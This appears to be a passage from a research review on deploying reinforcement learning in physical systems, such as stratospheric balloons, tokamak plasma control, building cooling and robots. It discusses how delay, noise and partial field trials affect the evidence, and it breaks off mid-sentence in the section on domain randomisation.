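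Time is the remaining obstacle for slow systems. If one trial is a day of heating in an office, the 394 trials needed to tell an 80% success rate from a 90% one would take more than a year in one building, and the two methods would be tested in different weather. Access limits testing on experimental fusion reactors. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Centre trained a policy in simulation, then used it to control the magnetic fields in a real reactor, and only institutions with access to that reactor can repeat the test.

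## The view that research should start from one application

Some researchers think an operator's needs should determine which physical system a method is tested on and under what conditions. On this view, whether a method copes with delay depends on the application. DeepMind's controller for a fusion reactor had 50 microseconds to compute each command, while its controller for cooling buildings had a minute, over a million times as long, so a method far too slow for the reactor could be fast enough for the building. They therefore think a team should choose an application, find out what conditions its operator has to deal with, and measure robustness against those.

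Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, call for "use-inspired" research of this kind. Their survey concerns systems that interact with people, such as health apps, but they also say that deep reinforcement learning in general has succeeded where the program could practise extensively, either on the target system or in an accurate simulator, and where the system changed little afterwards. Researchers can't learn from a general benchmark whether a particular application meets those two conditions.

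### Problem space and operation space

Garau-Luis and colleagues use three overlapping sets of situations to explain why prototypes are rarely deployed. The *problem space* contains everything that could happen in the real world. For a self-driving car, that means all roads, traffic and places. The *known problem space* is the part designers can identify in advance. The *operation space* contains the situations the system must handle well for the operator to consider it a success. These situations depend on the quality of service the operator has to provide.

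The operation space can extend beyond the known part. For example, a cooling company may have to keep a hospital comfortable during a heatwave hotter than any on record.

Designers usually test a prototype on situations that are known and relevant to the operator. The resulting policy handles those situations and some similar ones, but not the whole operation space, and Garau-Luis and colleagues think operators hesitate because of this shortfall. Domain tailoring makes the problem worse, because an operator might prefer a policy that does slightly worse in one scenario but works in more scenarios overall.

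They suggest three options. Researchers can build policies that generalise better, build several policies and let the operator choose between them, or use other methods in situations that are too complex for a learned policy. Building several policies takes a lot of work if each has to be tailored separately.

The robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube is an easy case, because its operation space is small and the policy almost certainly covers it. Projects that used the same approach for driving or indoor navigation tested their policies only in very controlled conditions.

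A team using the framework to guide testing can't tell when it has tested enough, because nobody can list the unknown part of an operation space. The framework is more useful for examining a finished deployment, where one can ask which situations the learned policy had to handle and what handled the rest.

### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, a sister company of Google, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. Its balloons could only move up or down, so they steered by finding a height at which the wind blew in a useful direction. In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Candido (2020), Loon's chief technology officer at the time, describes how the company worked with Google AI to train a policy to steer the balloons. The policy was trained for tens of millions of flight hours in Loon's own simulator.

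The team took the training winds from historical records and added random noise because wind data are sparse, according to Cosmos' *AI makes its mark in the stratosphere*. Garau-Luis and colleagues point out that a balloon does not change the wind. Recorded winds therefore remain valid whatever the policy does, unlike recorded room temperatures, which would stop being valid as soon as a policy changed the cooling.

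In July 2019, a balloon with a learned controller flew over Peru and stayed closer to its target than a nearby balloon controlled by StationSeeker, Loon's existing controller. A larger test followed over the Pacific, at a location where StationSeeker performed very well. The learned policy steered a group of balloons for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, with the goal of keeping them within 50 kilometres of a fixed point. Candido reports that it kept them in range more often than StationSeeker did and used less power.

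Loon then put the policy into regular use, but the company closed in 2021, so the policy's operating record is short. Google Research's *The Balloon Learning Environment* later turned the problem into a public simulated benchmark, with a version of Loon's controller for comparison. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trained and tested its policies in simulation.

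Reinforcement learning is no longer the only candidate for the task. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (2020), Bellemare, Candido and colleagues wrote that forecast errors, sparse wind measurements and the need for real-time decisions ruled out conventional control techniques. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies one of the main alternatives, model predictive control, which uses a model to plan several steps ahead and revises the plan as new measurements arrive.

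### Plasma in a fusion reactor

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion reactor that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their atoms. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies to control TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. Each policy read about 90 magnetic and electrical sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils ten thousand times a second. A conventional system uses several separate controllers, which take engineers substantial work to adapt to each new plasma shape.

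The policies learned entirely in a simulator, usually in one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. They then ran on the reactor without further training. Degrave and colleagues considered it reasonable to aim for a plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of the target and a boundary within 2 centimetres. In the basic test of about 0.9 seconds, the typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. Other policies produced more unusual plasma shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel throughout its 0.2-second test.

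Much of the preparation was specific to TCV. Degrave and colleagues estimated the delays and sensor noise from the reactor's own data, and varied the plasma's unknown properties only within ranges seen in earlier experiments. The main advantage of starting from an application is that researchers can base the size of the perturbations on the actual machine. The realworldrl-suite's designers had no particular machine on which to base theirs, which included making a robot's shin five times its normal length.

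The team also had to work around known faults. The simulator was inaccurate under some conditions, so the team penalised policies that entered them during training. TCV's power supplies sometimes stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction, so the team also penalised currents near zero. The policy learned to raise the voltage as the current reversed, which prevented the sticking.

Later work has extended these results, but such controllers are not yet routine. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Centre returned to TCV in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) to improve accuracy, reduce persistent errors and shorten training. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports the first use of the approach on DIII-D, another tokamak, where the policies met their targets from the first run without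 further tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites studies for three more machines, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U, although at least one study's title refers to a simulation. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) tested a related neural controller on TCV and lists routine operation as future work.

### Cooling plants without a simulator

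Unlike the balloon and fusion teams, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) did not have a good simulator for their work in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Working with the equipment company Trane, they controlled chiller plants, which cool the water used for air conditioning, at two sites. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

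They started with less than a year of records from each plant's existing controller, a set of hand-written rules. The new controller chose among actions as follows:

1. Every five minutes, generate about 100,000 possible combinations of settings that satisfy the fixed limits on actions.
2. Use a group of neural networks to predict the energy use and 24 other quantities, such as temperatures, for each combination.
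3. Discard combinations that are likely to break a limit, with a wider safety margin where the networks disagree.
4. Usually choose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but sometimes try a less certain one to learn from it.
5. Retrain the networks each day with the new data.

Each test lasted only three months. The learned controller and the rules ran each plant on alternate days, and Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. Engineers had improved the rules before the tests, so the savings might be larger in a plant without those improvements. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment ran near its maximum and there were fewer settings to choose from.

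Because the rules had always produced many of the same settings, the networks trained on the historical data learned to predict energy use from the weather and load alone, without using the actions. Their predictions looked accurate on that data but were useless for choosing new settings. Luo and colleagues caught this by checking the networks against expert knowledge, for example by asking how much energy use should change if a chiller's target temperature rose by half a degree Fahrenheit.

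The cooling work still consists of two trials, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts as the evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but not as a broad, lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one that cools Google's data centres, but the survey does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is more than predictive control.

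### What the policies did not have to handle

All three teams limited how much depended on the learned policy. Loon surrounded its neural network with a safety layer. On TCV, a traditional controller created the plasma and held it in place for the first 87 milliseconds before the learned policy took over. The cooling policy only recommended settings to the existing controllers. The building's software checked each recommendation, and the rules took over again when the policy could find no safe action. Luo and colleagues also kept one decision out of the policy's control, the order in which the chillers switch on and off, because operators can change it only every few weeks.

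This applies the third of Garau-Luis and colleagues' suggestions, and it is sensible engineering. But three months of cooling without serious trouble shows that the policy, the safety checks and the fallback rules worked together, not that the policy alone would have been safe.

There also has to be a fallback. Degrave and colleagues could not guarantee that their policies would avoid disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly escapes control. They recommend a simpler backup controller or automatic shutdown for any tokamak that a disruption could damage.

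### A month in an occupied house

One review found that 11% of building studies were tested in real buildings, and another found 23%. Homes have received even less attention than commercial buildings. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) found only four earlier peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning in homes, totaling 43 days. The table lists those four tests and the paper's own, with the year the paper gives for each.

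| Place and year | Days tested | How the policy trained beforehand | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, Belgium, 2016 | 3 | 15 days in the building | Lower peaks in solar power sent to the grid |
| Knoxville, US, 2020 | 5 | Simulator | 11–21% lower cost |
| Dübendorf, Switzerland, 2022 | 5 | Simulator | 27% less energy |
| Dübendorf, Switzerland, 2025 | 30 | Simulator | 26–32% less energy |
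| West Lafayette, US, 2026 | 30 | Records from the house | 20.9% less energy |

The percentages are not directly comparable. The Knoxville result, for instance, compares the real house with a simulated baseline, so an error in the simulator would change the reported saving.

Mulayim and colleagues used reinforcement learning and MPC, for one month each, to adjust a heat pump's thermostat in the same occupied house in Indiana. After correcting for weather, they compared energy use under each controller with energy use at a constant thermostat setting.

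| | Reinforcement learning | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.6–38.3% | 4.4–30.9% |
| Reports of discomfort | 3 | Comfort remained acceptable |
| Estimated work for another house | 6 days | 9 days |

These savings do not show that reinforcement learning was better, because they differ by less than three percentage points and each interval is more than 25 points wide. Reinforcement learning also kept the house cooler, which reduces heat loss, so some of its saving may have come from making the house less comfortable.

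The difference in labour may matter more to an installer. Either method would need about four days for sensors and setup. MPC would then need about five days of work on the controller, and reinforcement learning about two. These are estimates from one team and one house.

The test also exposed practical problems. Mulayim and colleagues planned to use an existing method, Gnu-RL, but found it unworkable and had to modify it substantially. In the modified version, the policy chooses how much electric power the heat pump should use, but the house's heating can be controlled only by setting a thermostat temperature, so the software has to convert the chosen power into a temperature. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues conclude from their review that engineers have to judge deployment by details like this, because each connection to a building's controls has its own requirements.

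Some controller failures have little to do with learning. Mulayim and colleagues describe another team's comparison in a commercial test building, where reinforcement learning saved 48% and a form of predictive control saved over 50%. Failures there often came from communication errors between programs. A simulated benchmark for delay or noise would not normally include a lost connection to the building's server.

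### How partial trials overstate savings

Even a test in a real building can give a misleading result if it covers only some of the rooms. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 field demonstrations of advanced control in commercial buildings, not all of which used reinforcement learning. Only 34 controlled a whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat flowing between controlled and uncontrolled rooms.

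Khabbazi and Kircher calculated how large the error can be. For one controlled zone beside one uncontrolled zone, with energy prices that are the same in both and change slowly, it is

$$\frac{\text{overestimate}}{\text{true saving}}=\frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

Here α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the two zones, and α₁₀ measures how easily it passes between the controlled zone and the outdoors. The error is large for a room with thin inner walls and well-insulated outer walls. A room with no outer walls has no true saving, because its neighbours' heating has to supply any heat that its own does not.

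An example is a simulated two-zone building during five cold days. The advanced controller manages a quarter of the floor area and usually keeps it cooler than normal.

| | Normal control | Advanced control in zone 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 1 | $10.17 | $8.34 | −$1.83 |
| Zone 2 | $30.49 | $31.70 | +$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | −$0.62 |

A researcher who metered only zone 1 would report a saving of 18%. The building as a whole saved 1.5%.

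Some of the 46 partial trials may be more accurate than this. The error depends on how far the controller changes a room's temperature, so it would be small in absolute terms if temperatures stayed close to normal. Researchers can also correct for it using temperature readings and an estimate of how easily heat passes through the walls. The Indiana test avoids the problem because it covered a whole house. The two Dübendorf tests took place in residential units within a larger building, so their savings could include some heat from neighbouring units.

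Supporters of starting from an application want results that an operator can rely on, and operators of office buildings pay for the whole building. A field trial in a real building does not provide such a result if it measures only one room.

### What one application teaches about another

The main objection to this approach is that success on one system may be weak evidence of success on another. In the cooling project, the clearest example, Luo and colleagues worked with Trane and the building managers to set 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. They also selected 50 inputs by hand and wrote special rules for particular pieces of equipment. They could not remove these additions one at a time to see which mattered, because each comparison would have needed a long test. Someone designing a controller for a factory therefore can't tell from the 9% and 13%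 savings which parts to copy.

A method tailored to one application can still be partly general, though. Luo and colleagues used the same underlying algorithm at both sites. Degrave and colleagues expected their approach to work on other tokamaks after changes to the simulator's settings, the targets and the rewards, because the same basic equations describe present-day tokamaks, but they said they could not predict how well it would perform. The DIII-D result partly supports them. That team used a different learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, but also trained in a plasma simulator and ran the policy directly on the reactor.

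Supporters of the application-first view can also reply that a deployment shows which challenges matter. Luo and colleagues report six challenges from theirs. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had already included four of these in their list of nine: limited data, complex constraints, changing conditions and real-time decisions. The other two were that the plant worked differently in cold and warm weather, and that some actions took effect within minutes while others mattered for weeks.

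The deployment also showed what the familiar challenges look like in practice. Chillers gradually lose efficiency as dirt and minerals build up, then recover suddenly when someone cleans them. This resembles the realworldrl-suite's schedule of gradual change followed by a reset, so that simulated perturbation is fairly realistic. The suite's treatment of constraints is less realistic because it supplies them already defined. The building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation but could not list every limit in advance, and some of the limits they did list conflicted, leaving no allowed action.

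This reply is convincing about how to choose research problems but less convincing about how to evaluate methods, because a deployment with six difficulties and eight remedies can't show which remedy worked. Finding that out still requires testing each difficulty separately, preferably at the level measured in the plant. Successful projects are also more likely to be published, so the well-known deployments may make tailoring seem to work more often than it does.

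### Where the four views disagree

The case for isolating challenges in simulation depends on whether the added delays, noise and faults resemble those of real machines, and in the settings published so far they often do not. Researchers who rely on a calibrated simulator need it to rank policies in the same order as the machine does, including policies trained after the calibration. Those who insist on physical tests have to show that they can run enough trials, which is feasible when testing a desktop robot for a large improvement, but not when the system is a power grid or the gain is two percentage points. Those who start from one application need to know how much generality they lose by tailoring a method to it. The tokamak results suggest that an approach can carry over between machines with the same physics, but there is little evidence that a method tailored to a chiller plant would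 help with a balloon or a walking robot.

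## Whether methods that overcome simulated delays overcome real ones

The simplest method for handling delay, which gives the policy the commands it has already sent as input, has helped a real robot learn. Most of the evidence for the more complex methods in recent papers still comes from simulation, where the delays can differ greatly from those engineers measure on physical machines.

### Adding past commands to the state

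State augmentation joins the latest available reading to all the commands issued since the sensor took it, so that the policy can allow for their effects. If the delay is always Δ steps, the policy's input at time *t* is

$$x_t=\bigl(s_{t-\Delta},\ \underbrace{a_{t-\Delta},\ \dots,\ a_{t-1}}_{\Delta\ \text{commands}}\bigr)$$

This extends Ramstedt and Pal's one-step construction to longer delays, and it restores the Markov assumption for the same reason. The next reading to arrive depends only on the present reading and the first command in the list. The other commands then move up one place, and the newest one goes on the end. This requires knowing the length of the delay, because a policy that receives three past commands when the delay is four steps cannot account for the missing one.

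A long delay also makes the input large. The two-legged walker has 17 readings and 6 torques, so a delay of 20 steps requires 17 + 20 × 6 = 137 inputs. The number of possible command sequences grows much faster than the input. A cart-pole allows only two pushes at each step, but over 20 steps there are 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, for every reading, and the policy has to learn what each one leads to.

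Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, added state augmentation to Soft Actor-Critic and trained it on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The average score over the whole of training was 8,608 without delay, 2,131 with a delay of five steps, 946 with ten and 111 with 20. These averages reflect slow learning as well as poor final policies. In theory the augmented problem has the same best policy as the delayed one, but a million training steps were not enough to find it.

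### Predicting the present state

A program can use the long list to estimate the machine's present state instead of acting on the list directly. It learns a model that predicts one step ahead, starts from the old reading, and applies the model once for each command in the list. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors accumulate. In the same experiments, a method of this kind scored 926 on a simulated pendulum with a five-step delay, close to the delay-free score of 964, but only 68 with a 20-step delay.

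If chance affects the machine's movements, the old reading and the commands are consistent with several present states. The probability of each is called the belief:

$$b(s_t\mid x_t)=\int\prod_{i=t-\Delta}^{t-1}p(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)\;ds_{t-\Delta+1}\cdots ds_{t-1}$$

The product is the probability of one path from the old state to the present one, and the integral adds up the probabilities of all such paths.

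Training can also use the missing readings, because they eventually arrive. In BPQL, a 2023 algorithm that several later methods build on, the critic judges each action using the machine's actual state at the time. Only the policy has to work from the old reading and the list of commands. Lee, Kim and Han's method, D²HPG, adds a second policy, which learns from the corrected records as if there had been no delay. The first policy then learns to match it. The researchers reason that two lists of commands that produce the same belief call for the same action, so the program does not need to learn about them separately.

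### Delays that vary

These methods assume a constant delay, so the simplest way to use them when the delay varies is to make it constant by waiting. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "conservative agent" that holds every reading until the longest possible delay has passed. If delays range from one to 20 steps, the policy always acts on readings 20 steps old, even when newer ones are available.

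*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents DA-Dreamer, a method that uses each reading as soon as it arrives. It fills in missing readings with predictions from a learned model of how the world changes. When a missing reading arrives, even if later ones came first, the program goes back to the moment the reading was taken and recalculates everything since. This requires a time stamp on each reading.

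The delay before a command arrives may also be unknown when the policy chooses it. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) has the policy send a table of actions instead of a single action. The first row is for a message that arrives one step later, the second for two steps, and so on. A small program on the machine picks the row based on when the message arrived. If a message based on the reading at step 17 arrives at step 20, the machine carries out the first action in the third row. If no newer message has arrived by step 22, it carries out the third action in that row.

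To fill in the table, the ACDA method has to predict which earlier commands will already have taken effect. It assumes that earlier messages took as long as the new one will. This assumption works well when delays change slowly, but poorly at the moment they jump.

### Results from four simulated studies

None of these four papers reports an experiment on a physical system, but the sample is too small to show how common simulated testing is in research on delay.

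| Method | Delay assumed | Simulated tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative agent, Lee and colleagues | Random, up to 5, 10 or 20 steps, with a known maximum | Six MuJoCo tasks | Best of the methods compared overall, but much worse at 20 steps than at 5 |
| D²HPG, Lee and colleagues | Constant and known: 5, 10 or 20 steps | The same six | At 20 steps, 11–53% above the next-best method |
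| DA-Dreamer, Karamzade and colleagues | Random, mostly up to 10 or 20 steps, with time-stamped readings | Six MuJoCo tasks and four robot-arm tasks | Large gains on three of the four arm tasks when delays were near 20 steps |
| ACDA, Wikman and colleagues | Random, and unknown when the policy acts | Five MuJoCo tasks | Best in 24 of 25 combinations of task and delay pattern in the main comparison |

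Waiting for the slowest reading lowers the conservative agent's scores more as the maximum delay grows. On a scale where 0 is the score of random actions and 1 is that of Soft Actor-Critic without delay, the agent averaged 0.91 when delays were at most five steps and 0.81 when they were at most ten. The same calculation gives about 0.47 for a maximum of 20 steps.

DA-Dreamer's advantage depends on how long the delay is. With delays of up to five steps, a simple policy that used the latest reading pressed a button in 99% of attempts, and DA-Dreamer did so in 90%. With delays of about 20 steps in a 50-step task, the simple policy succeeded in 12% of attempts and DA-Dreamer in 91%. A machine with a short delay may therefore not need a special method for handling delays.

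ACDA's lead depends partly on the delay that the constant-delay methods are set to assume. Wikman and colleagues first ran those methods with a cautious assumption about the longest delay. When they also tried shorter assumptions and counted each competing method's best result, ACDA still led in 15 of the 25 combinations. An engineer could therefore get some of the benefit without ACDA by choosing the assumed delay carefully.

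The papers do not list the missing physical test among their limitations or plans for further work. Karamzade and colleagues list accumulating prediction errors and extra computing time as limitations. The D²HPG paper lists strong randomness in the machine's movements and delays that vary. Wikman and colleagues want to handle more complicated delay patterns and send less data, and they discuss practical deployment in an appendix.

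### How a predictable simulator hides the cost of delay

Wikman and colleagues object that MuJoCo tasks are deterministic, a criticism that applies to much of this research. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so a policy with a perfect model could calculate the present state exactly from an old reading and the commands sent since. In principle, delay itself would then not lower the policy's score, and any loss would come from the difficulty of learning.

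They contrast this with a game in which someone tosses a coin at every step and the policy earns a point for naming the side showing. A policy that sees the coin is always right, but with a one-step delay it has to guess the next toss and is right half the time. State augmentation turns the game into a Markov decision process, but the past commands it adds to the state don't help predict the toss.

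Wikman and colleagues made their tests more demanding by adding random errors to the actions. On the simulated humanoid with a delay of 18 steps, BPQL scored 5,207 without errors and 1,692 when the errors had a standard deviation of 2.5% of each action's range. With a 15-step delay, the same errors made almost no difference. Each score is the best of 100 evaluations during training, and they attribute some irregularities in their results to chance, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain. The results still show that a method can seem unaffected by delay in a predictable simulator but fail when its actions become slightly inaccurate.

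The D²HPG experiments include a similar check at ten steps of delay. With the largest errors, which had a standard deviation of 5% of the action range, D²HPG's scores fell to between 65% and 84% of their original values, and BPQL's fell to between 69% and 89%. Multiplying these percentages by the published scores without errors suggests that D²HPG, which had led BPQL on all five tasks, would still lead on two but trail on the other three, though the differences are small on some tasks. Even so, a ranking that can change with a modest amount of actuator noise is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on a real motor.

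### Slow decisions on a real pendulum

*RT-HCP* (El Asri, Laiche and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy for delay with a policy that learned directly on a physical machine. The machine is a Furuta pendulum, a motorised arm that turns horizontally, with a pendulum hanging from its end. The policy has to swing the pendulum up and balance it, and the motor needs a new command every 20 milliseconds.

The delay here comes from computing. Some learning methods plan by simulating many possible sequences of actions, which takes longer than 20 milliseconds. El Asri and colleagues let these methods send several actions at a time, which the motor carries out while the computer works on the next batch. For a computing time *T* and a control period Δ*t*, the smallest sufficient batch is

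$$H_{\min}=\left\lfloor\frac{T}{\Delta t}\right\rfloor+1$$

The table shows the times measured on the robot and how soon each method reached a reward of 300, which is enough to complete the task.

| Method | Computing time | Actions per batch | Practice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, which does not plan | 16 ms | 1 | 53 minutes |
| RT-HCP, the new method | 36 ms | 2 | 20 minutes |
| RT-TDMPC | 47 ms | 3 | 33 minutes |
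| RT-PETS | 156 ms | 8 | Never swung the pendulum up |

RT-PETS predicted the pendulum's movements better than RT-TDMPC did, yet it failed. El Asri and colleagues blame its long computing time. This is plausible because RT-PETS had to commit to eight actions before it could respond to a new reading. But it also lacks the critic that the other two planning methods use, so computing time may not be the only cause.

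The experiment shows that sending actions in batches can work on hardware, but not how much the batches helped, because all three planning methods used them. RT-HCP's advantage may come largely from its other features, such as built-in equations for a frictionless pendulum and a small network that corrects their errors. TD3 had the shortest computing time but needed the most practice of the three methods that succeeded. Each curve comes from a single training run, so the order of the methods could change in another run.

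### Fine-tuning a large robot policy

*Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It uses vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One such model, π₀, takes about 100 milliseconds to generate actions on a consumer graphics card, and others take more than 300.

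These models generate a block of future actions at a time. The robot can stop while the model computes the next block, which makes its movements jerky. If the robot keeps moving instead, the model works from a reading that will be out of date when the new block begins.

Zhu and colleagues left the large model unchanged and trained a small policy to steer it. The large model starts from random numbers and gradually refines them into actions, and the small policy learns to choose better starting numbers. Their method, ARLI, gives the small policy two additional inputs. The first is the list of actions the robot will carry out during the computation, which is a form of state augmentation. The second is a newer reading, which the small policy can use because the large model needs the starting numbers only after it has processed the images.

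They also derived a limit on how much the delay can cost. Suppose the best possible policy loses at most ω by choosing each block of *k* actions *d* steps early. The policy that standard learning eventually finds then loses at most

$$\frac{\omega}{1-\gamma^{\,k-d}}$$

In a fully predictable system ω is zero. In the coin game it is large, so the limit gives little reassurance.

In the physical tests, a robot with two UR5e arms plugged a power connector into a box, put a shoe in a narrow bag, and positioned another bag using both arms. The delay was ten steps, or about 167 milliseconds if each step lasted a sixtieth of a second, as in the demonstrations the model had learned from.

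The original model succeeded in about 40% of attempts. With ARLI, the success rate came close to 100% on all three tasks after 100 to 125 episodes. Without the two additional inputs, the robot struggled to reach 80% success in the same number of episodes on the connector task and the two-armed bag task, and took nearly twice as long to match ARLI on the shoe task. Pausing the robot during each computation gave similarly poor results.

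A version of ARLI that had the list of actions but not the newer reading did about as well as the full method on two tasks, but failed to reach a high success rate when positioning the bag with both arms. This is the most direct physical evidence for state augmentation among these studies, because the comparison keeps the robot, the large model and the learning algorithm the same. Each success rate is an average over the last ten episodes, so one attempt changes it by ten percentage points, but the advantage appeared on three different tasks.

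In simulation, however, the policy needed both the list of actions and the newer reading to do well on the two tasks Zhu and colleagues used for this comparison. One possible reason is that the newer reading was less useful on the robot, where it was only three steps more recent than the original. In simulation, it was three steps more recent on the task with a four-step delay and ten steps more recent on the task with a 20-step delay. The simulated comparison also omitted a technique that smooths the join between blocks. The main benefit carried over to the robot, but the relative importance of the two inputs differed.

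### Assumed and measured delays

Simulated studies usually give delays in steps, but the length of a step varies between tasks. In the conservative-agent paper, a step lasts 8 milliseconds for the two-legged walker and 50 milliseconds for the four-legged ant. A delay of 20 steps is therefore one second for the ant but 160 milliseconds for the walker, which is close to the response time of Javed and colleagues' joystick robot.

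| Where the delay occurs | Size | How it varies | What the policy knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tests of D²HPG | 5–20 steps, or 40 ms to 1 second | Constant | The exact delay |
| Simulated tests of the conservative agent | 1–20 steps, or 8 ms to 1 second | At random | The maximum |
| University library Wi-Fi | Usually up to 8 ms, at most 392 ms | In bursts | The delay of past messages |
| Computing on the pendulum | 16–156 ms, depending on the method | By a few milliseconds | A time measured beforehand |
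| Computing on the two-armed robot | About 167 ms | Treated as constant | The number of steps |

Wikman and colleagues recorded the Wi-Fi delays by sending 100,000 messages from a laptop to a server, one every 8 milliseconds. Half came back within one step, 99% within 16 steps, and the slowest took 49. A conservative agent that allowed for the slowest message would use readings almost 0.4 seconds old, and the walker's policy would need 17 + 49 × 6 = 311 inputs.

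They then replayed these delays in the simulated tasks. The delays were realistic in that slow messages came in bursts, whereas the conservative-agent tests drew delays uniformly at random. But a delay recorded as 49 steps of 8 milliseconds, or about 0.4 seconds, becomes almost 2.5 seconds on the ant, whose steps are longer. The server also returned each message immediately, so the recordings leave out the time a policy needs to compute its actions.

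The delays in the two hardware studies were steadier because they came from the same calculation running repeatedly on the same computer. A method that assumes a constant delay may be enough for such a system. Methods for random delays are more relevant when the policy controls the machine over a wireless network. Even a steady delay needs some allowance for variation. RT-HCP's computing time averaged 36 milliseconds with a spread of 4, and its batch of two actions runs out at 40 milliseconds, which leaves little margin.

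The studies also disagree about whether the cause of a delay matters. The conservative-agent paper treats sensing, computing and acting delays as equivalent and considers only their total. El Asri and colleagues object that slow computing also reduces how often the policy can make a decision. A policy whose messages take 160 milliseconds to travel can still send 50 a second, but a single computer that takes 160 milliseconds to compute each decision can make only about six a second. This is the difference between latency and throughput that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described. An improvement with late messages in simulation is therefore weak evidence that a method will help a large, slow model.

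Another approach is to add delays to the simulator during training so that the policy will tolerate delay on the robot. Zhu and colleagues cite two studies of four-legged robots that did this, by Tan and colleagues (2018) and Hwangbo and colleagues (2019). The TriFinger and tokamak teams also included realistic delays in their simulators. But training with the delay may not be enough alone. In the D²HPG experiments, Soft Actor-Critic without past commands scored 45 on the walker after training with a five-step delay, compared with 3,306 without delay.

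### A physical test for the remaining methods

None of the four simulated studies shows whether its particular method would beat plain state augmentation on a machine. A Furuta pendulum could provide a first answer, because it learns quickly and an engineer can lengthen its delay by holding back commands. The experiment would have four parts:

1. Measure the pendulum's own delay in milliseconds, including how much it varies.
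2. Train three policies on it: one with no remedy, one with state augmentation and one with the new method.
3. Repeat the training under five conditions: the pendulum's own delay, an extra 80 milliseconds, an extra 160 milliseconds, the recorded Wi-Fi delays, and the same Wi-Fi delays in random order.
4. Run the same comparisons in a simulator and check whether the new method's advantage over state augmentation is similar.

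The last two conditions would show whether a method benefits from delays that come in bursts, as ACDA is supposed to. With five training runs for each combination, the physical part would need 75 runs. El Asri and colleagues gave each method 200,000 steps, or 67 minutes of movement, so 75 runs of that length would take about 83 hours. Five runs per combination could confirm a large advantage but not a gain of a few percent.

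The pendulum would not be enough to evaluate D²HPG, which is meant to help when the list of past commands becomes very long, because a pendulum with one motor adds only one input for each step of delay. Ahn and colleagues' four-legged D'Kitty has 12 joints, so a 20-step delay would add 240 inputs. If state augmentation failed to learn on D'Kitty at that delay and D²HPG succeeded, that would be physical evidence for the advantage seen in simulation. If both learned equally well, D²HPG's extra complexity would be hard to justify for a robot of that size.

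## Whether robustness to simulated noise and changed dynamics carries over

Training a policy across many varied simulators has helped some robots work in the real world. One bicycle robot rode a trail with this training and fell over at once without it. There is much less evidence that the method that scores best under simulated noise or changed dynamics also performs best on a physical robot.

### Preparing for the worst case

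An ordinary Markov decision process has a single set of dynamics, *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). A robust Markov decision process has a collection 𝒫 of possible dynamics, such as those of a walking robot on every floor from wet tile to rubber. The aim is to find the policy with the highest return under whichever member of 𝒫 is worst for that policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

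If the real machine's dynamics belong to 𝒫, the policy will earn at least this worst-case return on average. The calculation amounts to a game against an opponent who picks the dynamics. With neural networks, researchers often approximate it by adversarial training, in which a second network learns to disturb the robot while the policy learns to perform well despite the disturbances. *Keep on Going* (2025), for example, trains policies for humanoid robots against both persistent and selective adversaries.

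The resulting policies tend to be over-cautious because the minimum doesn't account for probability. A floor that the robot meets once in ten years can determine how it walks every day. To keep the calculation manageable, researchers also usually let the opponent choose the dynamics separately for every state and action. Unlike any real floor, the modeled floor can then turn slippery whenever the robot leans and sticky whenever it needs to slide.

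### Preparing for the average case

Domain randomisation maximises the average return instead. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, write the objective as

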